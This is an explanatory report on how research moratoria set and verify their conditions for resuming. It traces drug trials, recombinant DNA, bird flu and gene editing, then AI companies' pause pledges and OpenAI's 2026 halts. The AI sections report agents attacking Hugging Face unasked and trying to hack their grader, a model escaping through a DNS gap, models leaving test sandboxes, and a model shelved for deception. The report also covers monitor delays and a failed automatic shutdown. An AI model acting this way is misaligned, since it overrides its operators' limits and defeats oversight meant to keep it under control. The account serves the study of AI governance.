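Fixing the rules beforehand is the easiest part to copy. Marlow could publish how often it will sample the river, who will count the cells and what happens at each level. If it samples every week, it will need a higher threshold than for a single test, or it will eventually drain its ponds because of a false alarm.

Repeated testing can also make a dangerous AI model more likely to pass a safety test by luck. Suppose the model has a 20 per cent chance of passing on each attempt, independent of the others, and the developer can make small changes and try again. The model then has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A release condition should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a better score each time, and the developer should have to report its failures.

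Giving the data to outsiders is harder. Marlow could have a laboratory collect the samples and send the counts straight to a committee. An AI company can't be kept from its own test results this way, because it produces them and needs them to do its work. Evaluators embedded in the company can see the same results, but only after the company does. The company also lacks the drug sponsor's reason for staying ignorant.

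Giving a separate body the authority to resume requires no special science if the developer is willing to give up the decision. The research pauses in biology show that the choice of body matters a great deal.

Stopping boundaries themselves transfer poorly to technology moratoria. They need an agreed outcome to count and a comparison group that didn't get the treatment, but a river with algae in it has no identical algae-free river to compare it with. They also need harm to occur in small, countable amounts. The heart trial produced its result after 48 deaths and cardiac arrests among more than a thousand patients, and stopping then protected everyone who would have taken the drugs later. If a technology's first serious failure could be a catastrophe, there may be no interim result to review. Its developers would have to count near misses instead and stop after one, as Biotrial should have.

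The FDA's legal power is the hardest part to replace. The FDA can forbid a company to test a drug and later decides whether the company may sell it, so defying a hold would be ruinous. Marlow could give a committee the same data and written rules. If Marlow then refilled its ponds against the committee's advice, the members could do little more than resign and say why.

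## Deciding when work may resume in biology's research pauses

Biologists who have paused whole lines of research have seldom had a regulator to decide when work could resume, as a company does when its drug trial is on clinical hold. They wrote their own conditions for resuming, and then they or their funders decided when those conditions had been met.

A release condition can be a date, a completed process, or a demonstrated safety result. Marlow could use any of them.

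| Condition | Marlow stays shut until | What an outsider has to check | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 June | A calendar | The date arrives and nobody has learned anything |
| Completed process | A panel of ecologists publishes a review | That the panel met and published | The panel ticks boxes, or never finishes |
| Safety result | A laboratory shows that the strain dies within a day in river water | The experiment, and whether it resembles the river | No evidence is ever enough, or Marlow accepts weak evidence |

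The conditions that are easiest to check tend to reveal the least about safety. Marlow's neighbours can easily confirm that 1 June has come, but the algae will be no less hardy than they were in May. A laboratory result would address their concern about safety, but they would need a biologist to judge whether a test in a tank applies to a river in flood. This probably helps explain why some pauses that began with a promise about safety have ended when a committee finished its work.

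### The Berg letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Colleagues pointed out that *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and he put the experiment off. Within three years, cutting and joining DNA had become much easier. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of the scientists who requested plasmids, the small loops of bacterial DNA that can carry foreign genes, were planning the kind of experiment that Berg had put off.

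Berg and ten colleagues published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* on 26 July 1974 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. Researchers could still put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but were asked to weigh such plans carefully. The request was easier to accept because its narrow scope let most laboratories continue most of their work.

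The letter gave two versions of its condition for resuming work. Its main recommendation was to wait until scientists had "better evaluated" the hazards or had developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. Its last sentence required only that "attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards" and that there be "some resolution of the outstanding questions". A failed attempt at evaluation could partly satisfy the second version but not the first. The letter set no expiry date, but it called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave everyone a date to work towards.

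The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed". No inspector checked, so the claim can only mean that nobody reported a breach. There were fair reasons to expect that somebody would have reported one. The field was small, and people already knew from requests for plasmids who was planning which experiments. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique, signed the letter. A scientist who broke the pause would also have gained little without publishing the result.

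A later breach gives some idea of how well this informal monitoring worked. In early 1977, after formal rules had replaced the pause, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the clones. *Science* reported the episode that September, about half a year later, which would have been far too slow if a dangerous organism had escaped the laboratory.

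### What Asilomar decided

In February 1975, about 150 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether the pause should end. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) admitted in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that evaluating the hazards had "proved to be extremely difficult". Scientists knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help them survive.

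The hazards therefore remained largely unevaluated, so the case for resuming rested on the letter's other condition, that there be adequate ways to prevent spread. The participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions matched to a rough estimate of the risk.

| Risk level | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
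| Low | New combinations unlikely to make an organism more harmful | Safety cabinets, restricted access, no pipetting by mouth |
| Moderate | Putting animal-virus genes into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened strains |

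Some experiments stayed on hold, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

The weakened bacteria were the most important safeguard, but they were still mostly undeveloped when the meeting ended. Berg and colleagues expected them "in the near future", but the first suitable strain, from Roy Curtiss's laboratory in Alabama, was not ready until 1976. Their optimism did little harm because the riskier experiments could not start without such strains, so the error delayed research without exposing anyone to it. Other release conditions could likewise require that a safeguard exist before work resumes, rather than rely on an estimate of when it will be ready.

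In June 1976 NIH turned the Asilomar scheme into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. This is why Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, dates the moratorium from 1974 to 1976. The guidelines have been revised heavily but are still in force. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards, including unmodified germs.

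Stronger evidence about safety came only after the work had resumed. In the late 1970s, government scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into *E. coli* in a high-security laboratory and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus, and NIH relaxed its rules in stages from 1979. But the Berg letter had asked scientists not to join the DNA of animal tumour viruses to plasmids, as this experiment did. A pause that lasted until such experiments were shown to be safe would have blocked the research needed to show it. A pause with a safety condition therefore needs an exception for research that could satisfy the condition, preferably under the strictest containment available.

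### Two readings of Asilomar

Asilomar's admirers see it as a model of self-restraint. Scientists publicly stopped their own work over a danger that was still hypothetical, then drew up rules that made their experiments slower and more expensive. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA in the half century since.

Critics of the Asilomar meeting say that scientists kept outsiders out of the decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed the moratorium and "scientists alone decided to lift it". The Berg letter had asked for a meeting "of involved scientists". Some lawyers and journalists attended, but almost everyone with a say worked in the field or close to it. The organisers also left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, so participants could decide how to do the research safely without discussing whether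 some of it should be done at all.

Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, complicate both accounts. In July 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a review board of residents, none of them molecular biologists. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards. This showed that ordinary citizens could judge a technical release condition, which weakens the argument that Asilomar had to exclude them. But the board reached almost the same answer as the scientists had, which makes it harder to argue that the scientists had chosen a lenient condition to suit themselves.

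The critics have the better case on the sceptic's third premise, that the pausing party judges whether its own condition has been met. Most of the people who decided in 1975 that the safeguards were adequate wanted to resume the research. The NIH guidelines moved later decisions to a funder that could withhold money, although it also wanted the research done.

### Sixty days that lasted a year

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a pause.

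Their pledge, quoted in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, was that for 60 days they would do no research likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and no experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. The pause was meant to give governments and organisations time to discuss the work, but the pledge did not specify what the discussions had to achieve.

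An outsider could therefore check only the date, which passed in March without the rules that governments were supposed to be working on. The researchers extended the pause so that authorities could review the safety conditions, but they set no new deadline. Extending the pause was more responsible than resuming on day 61, but nobody could then say when it should end.

The researchers ended the moratorium themselves on 23 January 2013, after 369 days. By then the World Health Organization had issued safety recommendations for laboratories, and several governments had reviewed the conditions for the work. According to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, the signatories said their aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". The United States, the largest funder of flu research, was one of the countries where they had not yet been met.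 The signatories planned to resume work only in countries with clear rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*, so Kawaoka, who relied on American funding, still had to wait.

Fouchier told NPR that American officials might need another one, two or three years, and asked, "So, how long do you want us to wait?" (WFDD, *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research*). The American government published its new policies on 21 February, 29 days after the pause ended (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*). Fouchier could not have known that, and his complaint was reasonable, since an official process with no deadline can hold up research indefinitely. Kawaoka added that the viruses already existed in nature and that not studying them was itself dangerous. If he was right, each month of the pause set back preparedness, and a release condition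 based only on the risks of resuming does not account for that harm.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

On 17 October 2014, after a series of accidents at American government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for some "gain-of-function" experiments. The pause was self-imposed only in that the government was restricting its own spending, and researchers who depended on that money had little choice.

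The government had to define the scope of its pause on gain-of-function research more narrowly than the term suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines gain of function as any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, which would include adapting a vaccine strain to grow better in eggs. The pause covered only work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air.

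Even this definition covered experiments that few people had meant to stop. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so scientists who wanted to test treatments had been adapting the virus to make mice ill, which counts as making it more harmful to a mammal. The pause halted 21 projects. NIH exempted ten of them, five on MERS and five on flu, so they resumed long before anyone had met the release condition.

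In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover bat coronavirus experiments by the American organisation EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. But if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, the researchers had to stop and tell NIH at once. NIH relied on them to report this themselves. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly an experiment in which mice infected with an altered virus became sicker. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018.

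The pause would end when the government adopted a new funding policy, after an expert board had deliberated and a consultancy had assessed the risks and benefits. Laboratories did not have to show that accidents had become rarer. The assessment ran to more than a thousand pages but had little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, after more than three years, when the health department adopted an extra layer of review for grants for research that would make such viruses more dangerous.

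Outsiders could easily tell that the government had completed the process, but not what the new reviewers then decided. The department approved flu projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier without announcing it, and the public learned of the approvals from a report in *Science* in February 2019. A stricter policy in May 2024 did not end the secrecy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of such research, gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the government would not publish details of the work it evaluated.

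### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. In June, NIH gave its grant holders until the end of the month to say whether their own work complied, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The 120-day deadline passed without a replacement, as Reason (2025) noted that September. The new policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

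The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned the suspension into a ban for some research, with no condition for lifting it. It prohibits federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and that is meant to produce, produces or carries a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a germ spread more easily, widening the range of hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct germ. Projects that only might have such an outcome can receive funding after an independent body reviews them.

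Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will lift once agencies have published guidance on applying the policy and the review body exists. Anyone can check both conditions, and neither requires evidence that any experiment is safe. The 90 days allowed for setting up the body ended on 18 October. The policy gives 120 days for the guidance in one place and 180 in another, so that deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still describes the guidance as pending.

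Huxiu, a Chinese news site, reported in September 2026 that 40 projects halted in 2025 would remain on hold and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A review process can evidently fail by taking too long as well as by becoming a formality. Some of the scientists may have lost more than a year because officials missed their own deadline, regardless of how dangerous the experiments were.

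The policy does more than its predecessors to check compliance. Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal falls under it, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers say fall outside it. Even if an audit always exposed a false statement, a researcher who lied would have at most a 25 per cent chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to be more than four times as large as the gain to deter cheating. The penalty may well be that large, since violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, which would end many academic careers.

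Honest disagreement about the policy's wording is probably a bigger problem than lying. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the policy's categories are so broad that they could shut down useful work on infectious disease. Lipsitch, who wants tighter controls, said the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. An auditor cannot reliably identify a false statement when experts disagree about what would make it true. The policy also only encourages private laboratories that take no federal money to adopt similar oversight, and stopping their work would require new legislation.

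### The gene-edited babies

A norm on editing human embryos required a safety result and a second condition that was even harder to check. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. Nobody had said how to measure such a consensus or who would announce it, so the condition, read strictly, could keep the pause going for ever.

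He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, did not wait. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos, aiming to disable a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. Twin girls were born in the autumn of 2018. Chinese government guidelines had forbidden such work since 2003. But it needed only common laboratory equipment and a fertility clinic, and a pregnancy with an edited embryo looks like any other, so satellites and air samplers could not have detected it.

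The evidence that exposed He Jiankui came largely from him. On 25 November 2018, *MIT Technology Review* reported on documents that his team had filed in a public registry of clinical trials. He then released videos announcing the births of gene-edited children, which he had already been preparing to publicise, and presented his data at a second summit in Hong Kong on 28 November. He seems to have expected admiration. A scientist who wanted to create edited children without becoming famous might have stayed hidden much longer.

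Several American scientists had heard about He Jiankui's plans, and the Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello replied that he disapproved, but he didn't make the pregnancy public, and he remained an adviser to He's company. In 1974 the field was small enough that people had reason to trust that a breach would come to light. But informal monitoring works only if the people who notice a breach are willing to report it, and in 2018 the colleagues who found out had nobody obvious to tell and no clear duty to tell anyone.

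A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally. Earlier that year, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, had proposed a new moratorium in *Nature*. Countries would promise to allow no edited pregnancies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use only if it gave public notice, perhaps two years ahead, discussed the plan with other countries, assessed the science openly, and found broad agreement among its own people. The notice would give outsiders time to object. But the plan addressed governments that announce their intentions, and He Jiankui had told the public nothing until the twins were born.

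## AI companies' pledges to pause and what they did

The biologists who paused their research wrote the conditions for resuming it at about the time they stopped, while the largest AI companies wrote theirs before the models they covered existed. In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply one of its conditions.

### The if-then commitment

Most of these pledges are if-then commitments, in which a company promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous capability, it will halt work until certain safeguards exist. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, worked through an example in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, about the risk that an AI model could act as the expert adviser a would-be bioterrorist lacks.

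The trigger in Karnofsky's example is a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A developer with such a model may offer it only if even a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep a copy.

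The core promise implies a pause in training, though it doesn't mention one. A company that may not keep a finished model has little reason to finish it, so Karnofsky expects developers to stop when they see warning signs. To leave a margin for error, he suggests setting the trigger at the point when tests show that the capability is near.

Karnofsky describes several substitutes for the experiment nobody can run. Volunteers could try laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps in making a weapon but use a harmless germ. Researchers could let novices consult a human expert by text chat, note where the expert helped most, and check whether a model gives similar answers. The cheapest and most common test is a set of chemistry and biology questions. If a model does worse on these than a person working without AI, it probably can't replace an expert, but a good score is much weaker evidence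 that it can.

For the release condition, a team of testers tries to get past the safeguards and approves them only if the attempt fails. If the testers come from outside the company, someone else has judged whether the company met its own condition.

Karnofsky argues that a conditional commitment to pause appeals to people who disagree about how soon the danger will come. Those who expect it soon get safeguards, while those who doubt it will ever come expect the commitment to require only some tests. This probably helped the idea spread, but it also means some supporters agreed to a halt they never expected to face.

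### Ways out

Karnofsky's wording makes no exception for a developer whose rivals carry on. The companies' own pledges were less strict. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, promised that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". Those protocols included more precise testing, so Google could have responded by testing the model again instead of pausing.

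In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception that let it "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). The company said it would not do this lightly and would keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". The exception made the pledge depend partly on rivals, so an outsider checking it would have to judge the rival's safeguards as well as OpenAI's.

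Anthropic made the firmest promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, committing to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In the second version, published in October 2024, Anthropic said it might also lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small.

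The third version, published in February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to stop on its own. It separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Time reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Critics said Anthropic had dropped its central promise just as its models approached the levels the promise was meant to cover. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors continued at full speed. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, which would give outsiders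 more information than a threshold alone had.

Kaplan's argument is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Anthropic's restraint protects almost nobody if a terrorist can get the same advice from a rival's model, but a halt prevents Anthropic's own model from escaping its control whatever rivals do. The new condition is much harder to check than the old one. An auditor could in principle establish whether a model had passed a test and whether the safeguards existed, but not what Anthropic's leaders believed about their place in the race.

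### Who decides at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI ranks dangerous capabilities by level, and only the top level, Critical, affects development. The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework with the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches the Critical level in a field such as cybersecurity | A model reaches an alert threshold and the available safeguards may not suffice |
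| Scope | Further development of the model | Deployment or further development, which Google may put on hold |
| Release condition | OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | Google can apply adequate safeguards |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group, with a board committee overseeing | Google's internal governance bodies |

Google's wording became weaker over time. In 2024 it said it "would" put work on hold or take other steps, but by 2025 it said only that its response "may involve" a hold. OpenAI's commitment to stop is firmer, but its condition for resuming is odd. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes the promise to "halt further development" until "we have specified safeguards and security controls standards" good enough for the Critical level. Taken literally, OpenAI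 could resume once it had written the standards down. Elsewhere in its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI sets a stricter test, that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development. This test comes closer to requiring actual safety, but someone has to decide what is sufficient.

At both companies, whoever judges whether the condition for a pause has been met works for the company or sits on its board. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own leaders and can only make recommendations, much like a data monitoring committee whose members all work for the drug's sponsor. The sceptic's third premise, that the party judges its own condition, therefore holds for both frameworks as written.

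OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the European Union. It applies to models the company has released, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model might evade human oversight. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation and included internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". The promise to halt development seems to be largely one of those practices.

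### The August slowdown

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that act on their own through software tools) attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Amodei says that nobody had asked the agents to attack the targets they chose, and that they also tried to hack the system that graded their work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says the attack involved compromised accounts on four services.

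OpenAI defined its published thresholds by what a model could do, not by what it had done, but the attack raised the question of whether a model had already crossed one. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. On 25 July, Fortune reported that AI safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed this threshold.

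By OpenAI's account, the crossing came later and in a different model. On 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model that it said had played no part in the attack. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Acting on "cannot rule out" was sensible, because Karnofsky recommends that early trigger. But outsiders could not run the tests themselves, so they could not tell whether OpenAI should have acted on that trigger in July.

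The company stopped several activities:

- Straight after the attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet.
- From 7 August, it paused work on Astra that fell short of new security rules.
- For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.
- It put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold.

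Much other work continued, including Astra training and testing that met the new rules and smaller training runs meant to check the safeguards. OpenAI soon restored a limited way for models to execute code and then reviewed each research project separately. OpenAI's framework used the word "halt". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described it as requiring the company to "slow down" development of Astra, while Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) wrote that it required a pause.

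Whether OpenAI kept its pledge depends on which of its sentences is applied. It probably met the literal wording, because it had promised to halt until it had specified adequate standards, and it announced stricter controls the day after the trigger. But anyone who took "halt further development" to mean that Astra's training would stop had reason to be disappointed.

Some conditions for resuming work were more specific than others. A single research project could restart once it met listed requirements, such as better isolation from the internet, and an auditor could check each one. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" but did not say how much.

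On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* formally rated the model Critical and described the stronger safeguards it would have on release. By 11 September GPT-6 Astra was on the market, and Siddiqui reported that heavy use was straining OpenAI's computing capacity. The model had gone from a suspected danger to a popular product in five weeks at most. This could mean that the safeguards were ready quickly or that the standard was low, but the dates alone can't show which.

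The public learned of the two-week pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended, and OpenAI gave no start or end date. The company's word is the only direct evidence that the pause happened, and for its length and scope. Some indirect support comes from Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports that Sam Altman described the company's unreleased models as showing "various degrees of misalignment". A chief executive has little to gain by saying that about his own products, which makes a purely commercial explanation for the pause less likely. OpenAI also said the security work had brought "great cost and delays", and that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

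### The halt of 20 September to 1 October

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. It used the gap to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question.

A company can sincerely intend to stop a run and still be slow to do it. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot. OpenAI's own rule gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm when an alert is top-priority. An escape to the internet would presumably be top-priority, and staff took about five times that long to stop the run.

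This halt went further than the August one. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models. It would resume after validating its fixes and finishing more adversarial testing, in which people or models try to break the defences. It also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one. ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies use OpenAI's models kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

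In its public statement, OpenAI put the condition more loosely, saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). An outsider could ask to see the results of adversarial testing but has no way to check the company's confidence.

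On 28 September, during the halt, OpenAI published its proposal that developers prepare safety documentation before frontier training runs. It was still working on a framework for that documentation, and the halt ended three days later, so OpenAI probably resumed before finishing the standard it was recommending to everyone.

The public learned of the halt on 25 September, five days after it began. OpenAI published the halt's full dates in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported. Anyone could see that ChatGPT was still working, but the information about the escape, the alert times, the scope of the halt and its end date all comes from OpenAI. The company announced its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, more than six weeks after the halt ended.

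OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to a 28 September Reuters report that cited The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and worse at keeping to the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Shelving a release is a narrower step than a moratorium because training can continue, but it is easier to verify because outsiders can see that the product never went on sale. They can't see how badly GPT-6.1 Astra did in the tests, or whether OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra by the same standard.

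### Why the press counts differ

News reports disagree about how often OpenAI paused and when, mostly because they count different events.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | How the press counted it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Running frontier models with risky access to code or the internet | Probably Condon's first halt |
| From 7 August | Astra work below the new security standard | Usually part of the August slowdown |
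| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models | Fortune's first safety pause |
| On hold by 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Usually part of the August slowdown |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use | Condon's second halt |

Condon called the September halt the second in three months and dated the first to July, after the Hugging Face attack. Fortune described the pause announced on 18 August as the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety. Both accounts can be right if Fortune treated the July measure as an emergency repair. "Two pauses" is a fair summary if the stoppages in July and August together count as the first.

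Sources also differ on when the September halt began. Condon wrote that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI says that the halt began on 20 September, so Condon was probably dating the announcement. The headline on KQED's copy of the story also suggests that the behavior on government websites caused the halt, whereas OpenAI's incident report attributes it to the DNS escape. An observer who relied on the early coverage would have started looking for signs of inactivity five days late.

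Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the DNS escape matched a capability threshold in OpenAI's framework. The threshold OpenAI had published years earlier led to only a partial pause of work on one model, while the company's broadest halt followed an accident. Near misses may therefore be a better trigger for a pause than capability scores, as with early drug trials, though a company has to detect and report them. Axios reported that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August and that most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still hypothetical.

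Anthropic did not announce a comparable halt. Axios reported in August that the company considered its commitment to safe development unchanged and said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a halt. But its models had caused incidents too. According to 北京商报, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three in which a model had left its test environment through misconfigured network settings. The newspaper also reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze the settings of some reinforcement-learning environments and paused non-essential training. If so, Anthropic also stopped some work, but it set no public trigger or release condition that anyone could hold it to.

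### Pacing instead of pausing

AI companies have faced calls to stop since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked every laboratory in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading developers stopped. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argues that a pause made little sense then because models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

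By July 2026, many people inside the companies wanted at least the ability to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that automated AI research might outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for a pause or give a date or threshold for one.

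The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories were all individuals, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity, so the statement does not commit any company to anything. Axios nevertheless described the companies as having joined forces to sign it.

The employees described a situation like an assurance game, in which each side would prefer to slow down but fears doing so alone. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI did stop unilaterally that September, but only for eleven days. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

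In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels would greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for alignment research.

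The one step that Anthropic committed to alone was admitting embedded evaluators. They can check how carefully a company works, but admitting them doesn't oblige it to work more slowly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself with little human control), and pacing. He also said Anthropic had taken several first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

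In the same passage, Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This is a conditional moratorium that takes effect if the people who run the company change their minds. The pledge may be sincere, but no outsider could tell whether Anthropic had broken it.

### Too little, or too much?

Critics who want a real halt object that "pacing" lets companies sound cautious while carrying on. Axios called the term "anodyne" and observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. The length of OpenAI's pauses supports this complaint. Its two-week pause and September halt total 25 days, about a fifteenth of the shorter delay that Amodei thought would make a large difference.

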